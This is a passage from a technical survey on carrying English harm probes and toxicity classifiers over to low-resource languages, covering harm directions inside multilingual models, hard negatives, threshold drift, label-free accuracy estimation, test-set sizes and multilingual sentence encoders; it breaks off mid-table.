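A classifier moved with aligned word vectors can fail because the map misplaces words, or because the harm direction doesn't carry over even when every word is placed correctly. The hate-speech experiments couldn't separate these causes. Tests inside a multilingual language model can, because a single network processes every language and all its internal vectors have the same axes, so there is no map to fit. W in the earlier formulas becomes the identity matrix, and an engineer can apply the English weights directly to the vector of a Swahili prompt.

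### How much of the space the languages share

Common axes don't guarantee that a prompt and its translation get similar vectors, since each language could still occupy its own region. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured how separate the languages are in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, by training a small classifier to guess which of six languages a prompt was in. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time with vectors from an early layer, 40% with those from a middle layer and 96% with those from the last. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so the middle-layer vectors still contain some information about the language, but less than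 the early and final ones.

They also computed a harm direction for each language from 100 harmful prompts and 100 matching harmless ones. At that middle layer, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The average harmful and harmless vectors were 37.4 apart in English but only 22 to 25 apart in the Indian languages. Along the English direction, the gap in those languages is about 0.90 times that, or 20 to 22.5, a little over half the English gap. An English probe might still rank the prompts well, but its scores would be closer together and the English threshold might no longer fit. Sarvam-30B's developers designed it for these languages, so in other models and languages the harm direction will probably match the English one less closely.

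### Scoring other languages with an English probe

To build the probe, an engineer runs labelled English prompts through the model, records one vector per prompt (usually the last token's vector at a chosen layer), and fits a mean-difference or logistic-regression probe to those vectors. To test it on a low-resource language, the engineer runs prompts in that language through the same model and scores their vectors with the same probe weights.

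### Harm scores when models don't refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, with 23 languages and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They computed the mean difference from ten pooled high-resource languages, including Chinese and Japanese, so their probe is not strictly English. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, mostly machine translations.

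The probe's AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest results were well above chance. The models' refusal rates varied much more, averaging 87.9% for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals there had little to do with harm.

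Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent harm in these languages but often fail to act on it. The refusal figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the grading instructions counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may produce such an answer without helping the user. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages.

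A filter uses only the probe's score, so it could work even where the model doesn't refuse. But in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. Such a shift can push harmful prompts below the old threshold even if it preserves the ranking of prompts, as in the earlier example where every score halved.

A few labelled examples can be enough to set the new threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two per class often improved classification noticeably. They also tried a classifier that used ten directions instead of one. With 0 to 64 target-language examples per class, its average F1 was 0.895 for Gemma, 0.815 for Qwen and 0.720 for Llama. The Llama result is poor, since a filter that flagged everything would score about 0.70 on these test sets.

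Labels from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 when the added examples came from the test language and 0.908 when they came from a different low-resource language. The figures were 0.843 and 0.792 for Qwen, and 0.804 and 0.628 for Llama. A team with labels in Swahili but none in Yoruba might therefore benefit from the Swahili labels, depending on the model.

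Scores would probably shift down more with separately trained word vectors, because an imperfect map shrinks them in addition to any weakening of the harm signal in the target language. Resetting the threshold can correct both effects, but only if the classifier still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

### Easy and hard negatives

The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of negatives, the harmless texts in a test. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These are easy negatives, because a request for a recipe differs from a request for malware in subject, vocabulary and tone. A probe could tell such requests apart by detecting dangerous topics, without detecting what the user wants to do.

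They also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from two other collections, one translated by native speakers and one about Indonesian culture. Gemma's best classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 on the first and 0.902 on the second. But the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca, so these tests were no harder in that respect.

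Hard negatives are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An engineer investigating a cyberattack might ask how a malicious program works in the same words as someone who wants to deploy it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested how well probes separate such requests in English. He trained mean-difference probes on five language models with 100 harmful requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topics. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on an ordinary test but 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. With thresholds chosen on the easy data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

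Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared the two kinds of negatives across languages. Their easy test contrasted harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection with Alpaca instructions. Their hard test used XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the English version of each test and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The table gives AUROCs for two models.

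| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
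| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the English probe seems to work almost everywhere. With hard negatives, its score drops by about 0.2 in Telugu and Swahili, and in Amharic it performs close to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic in Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes chance. Balani and Panda therefore argue that the good results with easy negatives don't show that the models represent harm well in these languages.

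The test favoured the probe in two ways. The probe had been trained on hard negatives in English, unlike the probes Schwarz tested. Every translated test prompt also had its English original in the training set, so the probe had in effect already been trained on the content. It might score lower on new requests, even in the languages where it did well.

These results are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues. A model that only partly understands an Amharic prompt might represent its topic, such as weapons or fraud, but not whether the user wants to commit the fraud or report it. The topic is enough to distinguish the prompt from a recipe. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it fits the results on comprehension.

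### Translation, tokens and the choice of layer

A hard negative may differ from a harmful request by a single word, so a bad translation can erase the difference. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score out of 100 based on shared runs of characters. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Overall translation quality therefore can't explain the larger drop in Telugu. Amharic had the lowest chrF, 55.5, so translation quality could explain more of its result.

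But chrF can miss the errors that matter most here, which are those that change a prompt's correct label. A question about killing a computer process could become one about killing a person with most of its characters unchanged. Such errors do happen, as when the Bengali question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. A speaker of each language would have to read the prompts to rule them out.

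Across the nine languages, resource level still correlated with the drop in AUROC after Balani and Panda controlled for chrF. The correlation was about 0.70 for Qwen and 0.71 for Aya. They report p-values (the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance) of 0.038 and 0.032. These p-values don't seem to account for the extra variable. Correcting for it gives about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline.

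Tokenisation is another possible cause. For each word of the English original, Qwen uses 8.19 tokens in Telugu and 5.16 in Amharic, compared with 1.07 in Mandarin. Splitting words into many small pieces may make it harder for the model to work out what they mean. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops. Once the analysis included both chrF and tokens per word, resource level no longer had a clear effect in either model, and neither did tokens per word. Hindi is an exception, because Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic but its AUROC fell by only 0.069.

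Nine languages are too few to separate these causes, especially with only three at each resource level. The languages with little text also tend to have poor translations and inefficient tokenisation. The Telugu and Swahili drops appear in both models, so they are probably real for these prompts, but their cause is still uncertain.

The paper also describes its harmful prompts inconsistently. It calls the 200 harmful XSTest prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which describes the 250 harmless ones. This is probably a slip, since an English AUROC of 0.997 would be hard to explain if both groups were harmless. More seriously, the paper refers to a fixed pool of harmful prompts, but the easy test takes them from AdvBench and the hard test from XSTest. Both groups of prompts therefore changed between the tests, and some of the drop may come from the change in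 harmful prompts rather than the change in harmless ones.

The choice of layer may matter too. For each test, Balani and Panda used the layer where the probe did best in English. In Qwen, that was layer 13 of 28 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. In Sarvam-30B, the representations of different languages were most alike near the middle of the network and separated again towards the end. If Qwen behaves similarly, layer 23 could transfer poorly, and a middle layer might do better on hard negatives in Swahili.

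In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) provide a useful comparison by training a separate probe for each of 18 languages. They replaced the harmful phrase in each of 385 harmful requests to make a harmless twin with the same structure and length. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.85 in every language, including Swahili, except the five with the fewest resources. In Yoruba and Zulu, they approached chance in the late layers.

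For Swahili, this suggests that the model's vectors contain more information about harm than the English probe detects, although the prompts differed between the studies. A probe trained on Swahili labels could recover some of it. In the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu, even probes trained on those languages detected little, so an English probe would not work there.

Adding languages to the training data may not help when the probe has other problems. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts that mixed English with other languages. Retraining on ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, lowered the average AUROC by 0.006. But the original probe scored only 0.47 to 0.58 on the English prompts as well, so this result is weak evidence about transfer between languages.

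### Literal and culturally rewritten prompts

Translated English prompts may not resemble what people actually write, so Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) prepared two versions of harmful questions in Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations to make the literal version, then rewrote it in more natural local language to make the cultural version.

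For each language, the team subtracted the average vector of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. They compared the result, r_lang, with the English equivalent, r_en:

retained share = (r_lang · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% means harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative share means harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. The table gives the shares for the literal and cultural versions at layer 16 of three models.

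| Language | Mistral, literal / cultural | Llama, literal / cultural | Qwen, literal / cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models don't have a universal representation of harm that covers all four languages.

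The design can't support so strong a conclusion, because the harmless prompts came from a different dataset in English than in the African languages. The Twi prompts, for example, came from a collection of translated sentences. The vectors therefore reflect differences in subject and style as well as harm. Suppose the first number in a vector measures harm and the second measures style. If r_en is (1, 1) and r_lang is (1, −1), harm contributes equally in both languages, but the retained share is zero because the style differences have opposite signs. Kompella and Mahajan avoided this problem by using matched twins, which may partly explain why their cosines were so much higher, although they studied different languages and a different model.

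A low retained share also doesn't rule out good classification. In the earlier experiments on moving probes between models, a probe about 83° from the ideal one still kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC. Oppong and colleagues ran an English probe on the African prompts, but they report its confidence only for harmful ones. Without scores for harmless prompts in the same language, nobody can tell whether the probe separated the two groups.

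Cultural rewriting changed the retained share by at most 3.2 percentage points. Some of the rewriting was light, however. In one Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the only change was from "bandia" to "feki", both meaning "fake". Rewritten prompts could cause more trouble for a word-vector filter than they caused here, because it can't infer an informal word's meaning from the rest of the sentence, as a multilingual model often can.

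### From one shared space to two separate ones

Two separately trained embedding spaces are connected only by the fitted map, so a classifier moved between them has the map's errors as well as any difference in the harm direction. If the true harm direction in the other language has a cosine of 0.90 with the English one, and the map adds a 45° tilt in an unrelated direction, the cosine falls to about 0.64 (0.90 × 0.71).

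The results for multilingual models are still not a strict upper limit on how well word vectors could work. A general-purpose model may have seen very little Amharic, while an engineer can train word vectors on all the Amharic text available. Word vectors also avoid splitting a word into many tokens, which might prevent part of the collapse in Telugu and Amharic if tokenisation causes much of it. But a filter that averages word vectors ignores how words combine, so it would probably do worse than a language-model probe on hard negatives.

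A fairer test would use hard negatives that speakers of the language have checked. The AfriGuard prompts come close, because native speakers labeled them and the harmful and harmless requests share subjects. Researchers could use them to compare an English probe with a classifier transferred using aligned word vectors.

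## Setting the threshold and testing the filter without labelled examples

To use a classifier as a filter, someone has to choose the score above which it blocks a text. AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't determine which threshold to choose or the error rates at that threshold.

### Filtering when 1% of messages are harmful

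Suppose a filter's threshold was set for English, and a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. If the messages are in English, the filter catches 80 of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones. If they are in a low-resource language, it might catch only 40, because harmful texts tend to score lower in those languages. The false-alarm rate might stay at 5%, or fall if harmless texts also score lower.

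| Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 40% | 5% | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |

Moderators who check only flagged messages would prefer the filter in the last row to the one in the first, although it misses 60 harmful messages instead of 20. Accuracy is just as misleading because it is also highest for the last row, at 98.4%, compared with 94.9% and 94.5% for the first two. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone for any safety predictor.

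### Thresholds that stop working

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied what happens to a harm probe's threshold when a developer updates the underlying language model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the updated model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

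The false-alarm rate rose most when Mistral 7B's chat version replaced its base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while recall rose from 40% to 79%. If 1% of traffic were harmful, the harmful share of flagged prompts would fall from 28% to 5%. A later Mistral update instead cut recall from 74% to 37%, although AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The prompts were the same before and after each update, so only the vectors changed. Moving to another language changes the texts too, so it could easily shift the scores more.

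In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) changed both the model and the prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest prompts in four base models, then applied them unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as before.

Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, using their default threshold, a predicted probability of 50%. The base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the reasoning models' probes flagged 38% to 68%. The base models' probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test using only these easy negatives would again have missed the problem.

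A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Part of that drop may be because the probes were trained on the XSTest prompts, and classifiers tend to give more extreme scores to their training examples. The probes also separated harmful from harmless prompts less well on OR-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, so no threshold would have worked well there.

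A threshold set on one collection of text can flag too many harmless prompts in another. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection collection. On XSTest's harmless prompts, it flagged 31% with mean-difference probes moved between models and 27% with probes trained on the model itself. Most of the error therefore came from the change of text rather than from moving the probes.

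*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how language affects 25 language models fine-tuned to choose among options and give a probability for each. A confidence threshold that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English made them only 90.6% accurate in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the share of wrong answers about doubled. On average, accuracy outside English fell by 3.5 points but confidence fell by only 1.8. Overconfidence grew most on safety tasks in Swahili, by 11.6 points. These models have at least 26 billion parameters, and there is no obvious reason to expect a filter built on a small collection of text to do better.

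Fitting one threshold on several languages together can hide such failures. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested a system that sorted African-language tweets into three sentiment classes and sent uncertain cases to a person. A threshold fitted on 12 languages met its error target on average. But in Oromo and Tigrinya, which had no training data, the system labelled 9% and 17% of tweets itself and got only 34% and 38% of those right, about the rate expected from random guessing.

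### What unlabelled messages can fix

An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using only ordinary messages in the target language, provided nearly all of them are harmless. The engineer scores a large sample and sets the threshold so that 5% of the messages score above it. In a sample of 10,000, the filter then flags 500. If at most 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, at least 400 of the flagged messages are harmless, and the false-alarm rate is between 4.0% and 5.1%, regardless of how well the map or the classifier works.

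The same sample provides no information about recall. The list of scores could be identical whether the 500 flagged messages included all 100 harmful ones or none of them. When Alpman and Altun set thresholds on half of XSTest's harmless prompts, every method flagged about 5% of the other half. But recall was 81% for the moved mean-difference probes, 51% for moved logistic regression and 6% for the worst alternative.

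The sample also needs to be fairly large. Alpman and Altun used only 125 prompts to set each threshold, and in one of twenty random splits, the false-alarm rate on the remaining prompts was above 10%. Shire and Kim used 1,000 stored harmless prompts and brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where they tried this. Recall at the new thresholds ranged from 35% to 72%.

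Live traffic is riskier to use than a stored sample. Shire and Kim also tried resetting the threshold so that the same share of current traffic scored above it. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the additional high-scoring texts pushed the threshold up. A filter reset this way would let through the largest share of harmful messages during a wave of abuse. It would be safer to take the sample from a quiet period and have a speaker of the language skim the top-scoring messages.

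Even a correct false-alarm rate is only an average, so a filter that flags 5% of all harmless messages could still flag most of the neutral messages about migrants.

### The part of the error that unlabelled text can't reveal

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on a new kind of text. Leaving out a small allowance for limited samples, it is

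E_target(h) ≤ E_English(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the moved classifier and E is its error rate in each language. Any two classifiers of the same type as h disagree with each other at some rate in each language, and d is twice the largest possible difference between those two rates across all such pairs. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so an engineer can estimate d from raw text. Ben-David and colleagues estimated d roughly by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The worse that classifier does, the smaller d is likely to be.

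The last term belongs to the best joint classifier, the classifier g with the lowest total error across both languages:

λ = E_English(g) + E_target(g)

In the target language, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree, so E_target(h) is at most E_target(g) plus their rate of disagreement in that language. That rate is at most ½d higher than in English. In English, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most E_English(h) + E_English(g) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

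If the English error is 4%, ½d is 3% and λ is 1%, the target error is at most 8%. That guarantee would be useless for a harm filter if 1% of messages are harmful, because a filter that never flags anything would have an error rate of only 1%.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure λ without target-language labels. Suppose the map is perfect, the English classifier makes no mistakes, and the two languages' texts have the same distribution of vectors, so d is 0. Suppose also that 10% of the texts in each language contain a certain expression, which is always an insult in English. If it is always an insult in the other language too, λ is 0 and the moved classifier is always right.

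If the expression is a harmless exclamation in the target language, like the Italian one that made hate-speech classifiers fail, any classifier must get that 10% of texts wrong in one language or the other. λ and the moved classifier's error rate are then both 10%. The vectors and the English labels are the same whether or not the expression is harmless in the target language, so only labels from speakers can show which is true.

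In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible, which was reasonable because people praise books and deep fryers in many of the same words. The assumption is much less safe for insults in two languages. They also remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a classifier. An engineer only needs to measure the error of the classifier being deployed, which takes far fewer labels than finding the best possible one.

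### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy without any labelled texts in the target language. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled English texts. The engineer finds the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 exceed, then counts how many of 1,000 unlabelled target-language texts exceed the same level. If 800 do, the estimated accuracy is 80%. On mostly image-recognition benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

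Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. An engineer can determine the filter's accuracy on new data only if their assumptions establish how likely each text is to be harmful. Two common assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data.

Suppose an English test set has 100 harmful and 900 harmless texts, and the filter flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. In the target language, it flags 200 texts out of 1,000. One assumption, called covariate shift, is that a flagged text is as likely to be harmful in the target language as in English. In English, 80 of the 125 flagged texts are harmful, so under this assumption 64% of the flagged texts in the target language are harmful too.

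Under the other assumption, label shift, the filter still catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones, and only the share of harmful texts has changed. That share must be 20% to produce 200 flags, because 0.8 × 200 + 0.05 × 800 = 200. Then 160 of the 200 flagged texts, or 80%, are harmful. Nothing in the unlabelled data favours either answer. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

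*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the first assumption as common among methods of this kind. For a moved filter, it would mean that a Yoruba text mapped to a given point is exactly as likely to be harmful as an English text at that point. Mapping errors and differences in what counts as an insult both violate this assumption, and those are the problems the engineer most needs to detect.

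Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy in low-resource languages. In tests by Du and colleagues, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so a method based on confidence would probably overestimate accuracy.

Another method estimates accuracy from how often models agree. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) observed that when models' accuracy on new data has a straight-line relation to their accuracy on familiar data, the rates at which pairs of models agree often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert English accuracy into an estimate for the target language. The paper does not claim the pattern is universal, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets where the straight-line relation between accuracies fails.

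Harm classifiers trained on the same English labels and run through the same map will tend to make the same mistakes. If they all flag a harmless exclamation, for example, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. Even a good estimate of accuracy would be little guide to recall when harmful texts are rare.

### How many labels a test needs

Measuring recall directly takes fewer labels than one might expect. The usual approximation for the number of harmful examples is

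n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected recall, m is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall near 80% and a margin of 10 points, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. A margin of 5 points takes 246 examples. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 5% to within 2 points takes 457 harmless examples, though unlabelled traffic can supply most of that information.

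Even fewer examples are enough to expose a very bad filter. If recall were 80%, the filter would catch two or fewer of ten randomly chosen harmful texts less than once in ten thousand tries, so an afternoon with one speaker could rule out the worst failures. But 62 examples are only enough to estimate overall recall. Testing a filter meant to catch both threats and hatred of women takes about that many examples of each.

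Finding 62 harmful texts is harder than labelling them. If 1% of messages are harmful, a speaker would have to read about 6,200 random ones, which takes about 26 hours at four a minute. Reading only the flagged messages is faster, but it can't measure recall because the missed texts aren't among them. Searching for known slurs mostly finds the abuse that a filter is most likely to catch. User-reported messages are probably a better source, and speakers can add their own examples.

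Having a language model translate an English test set is cheap, but it inflates classifiers' scores. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model, and the models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. In reading comprehension, the gap between English and Tamil scores was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's.

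*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC from a labelled sample combined with many unlabelled texts. This could make estimates from a small test set more precise, but the method still requires some labelled examples.

### Labels for testing but not for training

Labels can also improve the threshold. For Du and colleagues' models, 50 labelled items per language raised the average accuracy of accepted answers outside English from about 92.5% to 93.7%, and 200 raised it to 94.7%. Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 per language. They also found that the labels must come from the traffic the system will receive. When they set thresholds on one official part of the tweet collection and tested them on another, the system kept the correct label among its options for only 80%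 of Moroccan Arabic tweets, instead of the intended 90%.

However, a better threshold doesn't fix a weak ranking. To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of their answers, compared with 85% in English.

So it is reasonable to train a harm filter without labelled data in the target language, but not to deploy one without it. English can supply thousands of training examples, and Aziz and colleagues found that labels from another low-resource language sometimes help too. Test labels have to come from the target language, because they are used to measure how the filter behaves in that language.

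With about a hundred labelled texts, an engineer can also compare the moved classifier with a newly trained one. The engineer trains a new classifier on four-fifths of the texts, tests both classifiers on the remaining fifth, and repeats this with a different fifth each time until every text has been used for testing once.

A project that can't get even that many labels could use the scores to decide which messages a human moderator reads first, instead of blocking anything automatically. The moderator's decisions then become labels. The moderator should also read a random sample of low-scoring messages, since any harmful messages the filter missed would be among them.

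## Other routes that need no labels in the target language

A filter built on aligned word vectors is worth deploying only if nothing easier works better. An engineer with English labels and none in the target language can also use a sentence encoder that already covers the language, translate messages into English, or download a multilingual guard model. In each case, someone else has already connected the languages, usually with far more data and computing power than a small project has.

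### Sentence encoders with a small classifier on top

A multilingual sentence encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. The engineer runs labelled English texts through the encoder, trains a classifier on the vectors, and can then apply the classifier to any other language the encoder covers. The engineer doesn't need to fit a map between languages, because the encoder's training has already aligned them. LASER is one such encoder, and it transferred some hate-speech detection to new languages in experiments by Aluru and colleagues.

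In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) built a toxicity classifier on SONAR, an encoder that covered 200 languages in text at the time. They had annotators label short speech clips for profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and bullying. English and Spanish had 20,000 clips each, and 28 other languages had 4,000 each. The classifier is a small neural network with about 600,000 parameters.

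After training only on English and Spanish, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.78 on transcripts in the other 28 languages. Adding labels from those languages raised the average only to 0.80, perhaps because some of them had very few toxic training examples (as few as 39). The version trained only on English and Spanish scored 0.90 in Finnish, 0.66 in Swahili and 0.60 in Italian, so plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee a good result.

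The classifier also did better than lists of toxic words, which exist for 200 languages. The lists caught 35% of the toxic clips on average, with a precision of 0.17. The classifier caught 42%, with its threshold set for a precision of about 0.3 in most languages.

Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, replaced SONAR with OmniSONAR, a newer encoder for more than 1,600 languages, and named the resulting classifier OmniTOX. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 30 languages:

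| Encoder and classifier | Languages with training labels | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR, MuTox | 30 | 0.798 | 0.645–0.949 |
| OmniSONAR, MuTox settings | English and Spanish | 0.821 | 0.623–0.974 |
| OmniSONAR, MuTox settings | 30 | 0.854 | 0.682–0.975 |
| OmniSONAR, new settings (OmniTOX) | 30 | 0.860 | 0.664–0.972 |

The classifier on the new encoder, with labels only in English and Spanish, did better than the old one with labels in all 30 languages. The 0.821 average includes English and Spanish, but they are only two of the 30.

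These 30 languages are also the only ones in which anyone has tested how well OmniTOX detects toxicity. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that its performance in the other 1,570 or more is unvalidated. Outside English and Spanish, each tested language has a test set of only 137 to 245 texts. Under 3% of the Bengali clips in the MuTox tests were toxic, so a Bengali test set of that size might contain only about five toxic texts.

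### How OmniSONAR learns a new language

Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, started from a Llama language model and trained an encoder on translations among 200 languages. They then froze this encoder as a "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", on translated text in about 4,200 language varieties. For most of these varieties, the text came from sources such as the Bible, the PanLex dictionaries and Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences.

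Let x be the student's vector for a sentence in a new language, and y the teacher's vector for its translation. Training lowers

−log( e^(60 cos(x, y)) / Σ e^(60 cos(x, yₖ)) ) + 0.1 ‖x − y‖²

where the sum runs over the teacher's vectors for all the translations in the current batch, including the right one. The second term is the same squared distance that Procrustes minimises. But Procrustes can only rotate finished vectors, while this training changes the encoder that produces them, so it doesn't need the two languages to have the same shape to begin with.

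The first term penalises the student when a wrong translation is too close. Suppose x has a cosine of 0.60 with the right translation and the batch contains one other sentence. If the cosine with that sentence is 0.55, the first term is about 0.05. If it is 0.62, the term rises to about 1.46.

Without the first term, the student failed to learn the new languages. When the second term had too little weight, the student still matched sentences to their translations, but its vectors drifted away from the teacher's space. That would hurt a harm classifier, because its score depends on where a vector lies and not only on which vector is nearest.

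Janeiro and colleagues tested the encoder by looking up each sentence's nearest English neighbour and counting how often it was the wrong one:

| Test | Languages | SONAR errors | OmniSONAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, the 200 base languages | 201 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Bible | 1,560 | 68.7% | 3.9% |
| BOUQuET, text from several domains | 177 | 32.2% | 16.4% |
| African languages | 38 | 33.4% | 22.3% |

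The Bible result covers by far the most languages, but it is the least informative for a harm filter because the training data included other Bible text. The error rates on BOUQuET and the African languages are probably a better guide to how the encoder would handle ordinary messages, though slang would make those messages harder still.

The shared space works very well for simple classification. A topic classifier trained on French sentences kept an average of 99.4% of its French accuracy across 199 other languages. Toxicity is harder to transfer than topic, and Alastruey and colleagues point out that OmniSONAR was not specifically trained to preserve distinctions related to toxicity.

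Janeiro and colleagues also trained versions of the encoder on subsets of the languages to test how well it handled the ones left out. Training on better-resourced languages, many of them related to the unseen ones, lowered the search error in the lowest-resource group from about 60% to 40%. When the unseen languages came from different families than the training languages, the error fell by only 2 to 5 points. An engineer working on a language without relatives in the training data should therefore expect little help from the encoder.

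### Translating messages into English

A system that first translates each message into English can use an English classifier unchanged. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with classifying the original text in 17 languages, using texts that people had written and labelled. They combined translation systems such as GPT-4o and NLLB, an open model for 200 languages, with ready-made toxicity classifiers.

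The table gives AUROCs for the best combination on each side. None of the direct classifiers were trained on data from the same source as the test, though some were trained on other labelled text in the language.

| Language | Original text | Translated text |
|---|---|---|
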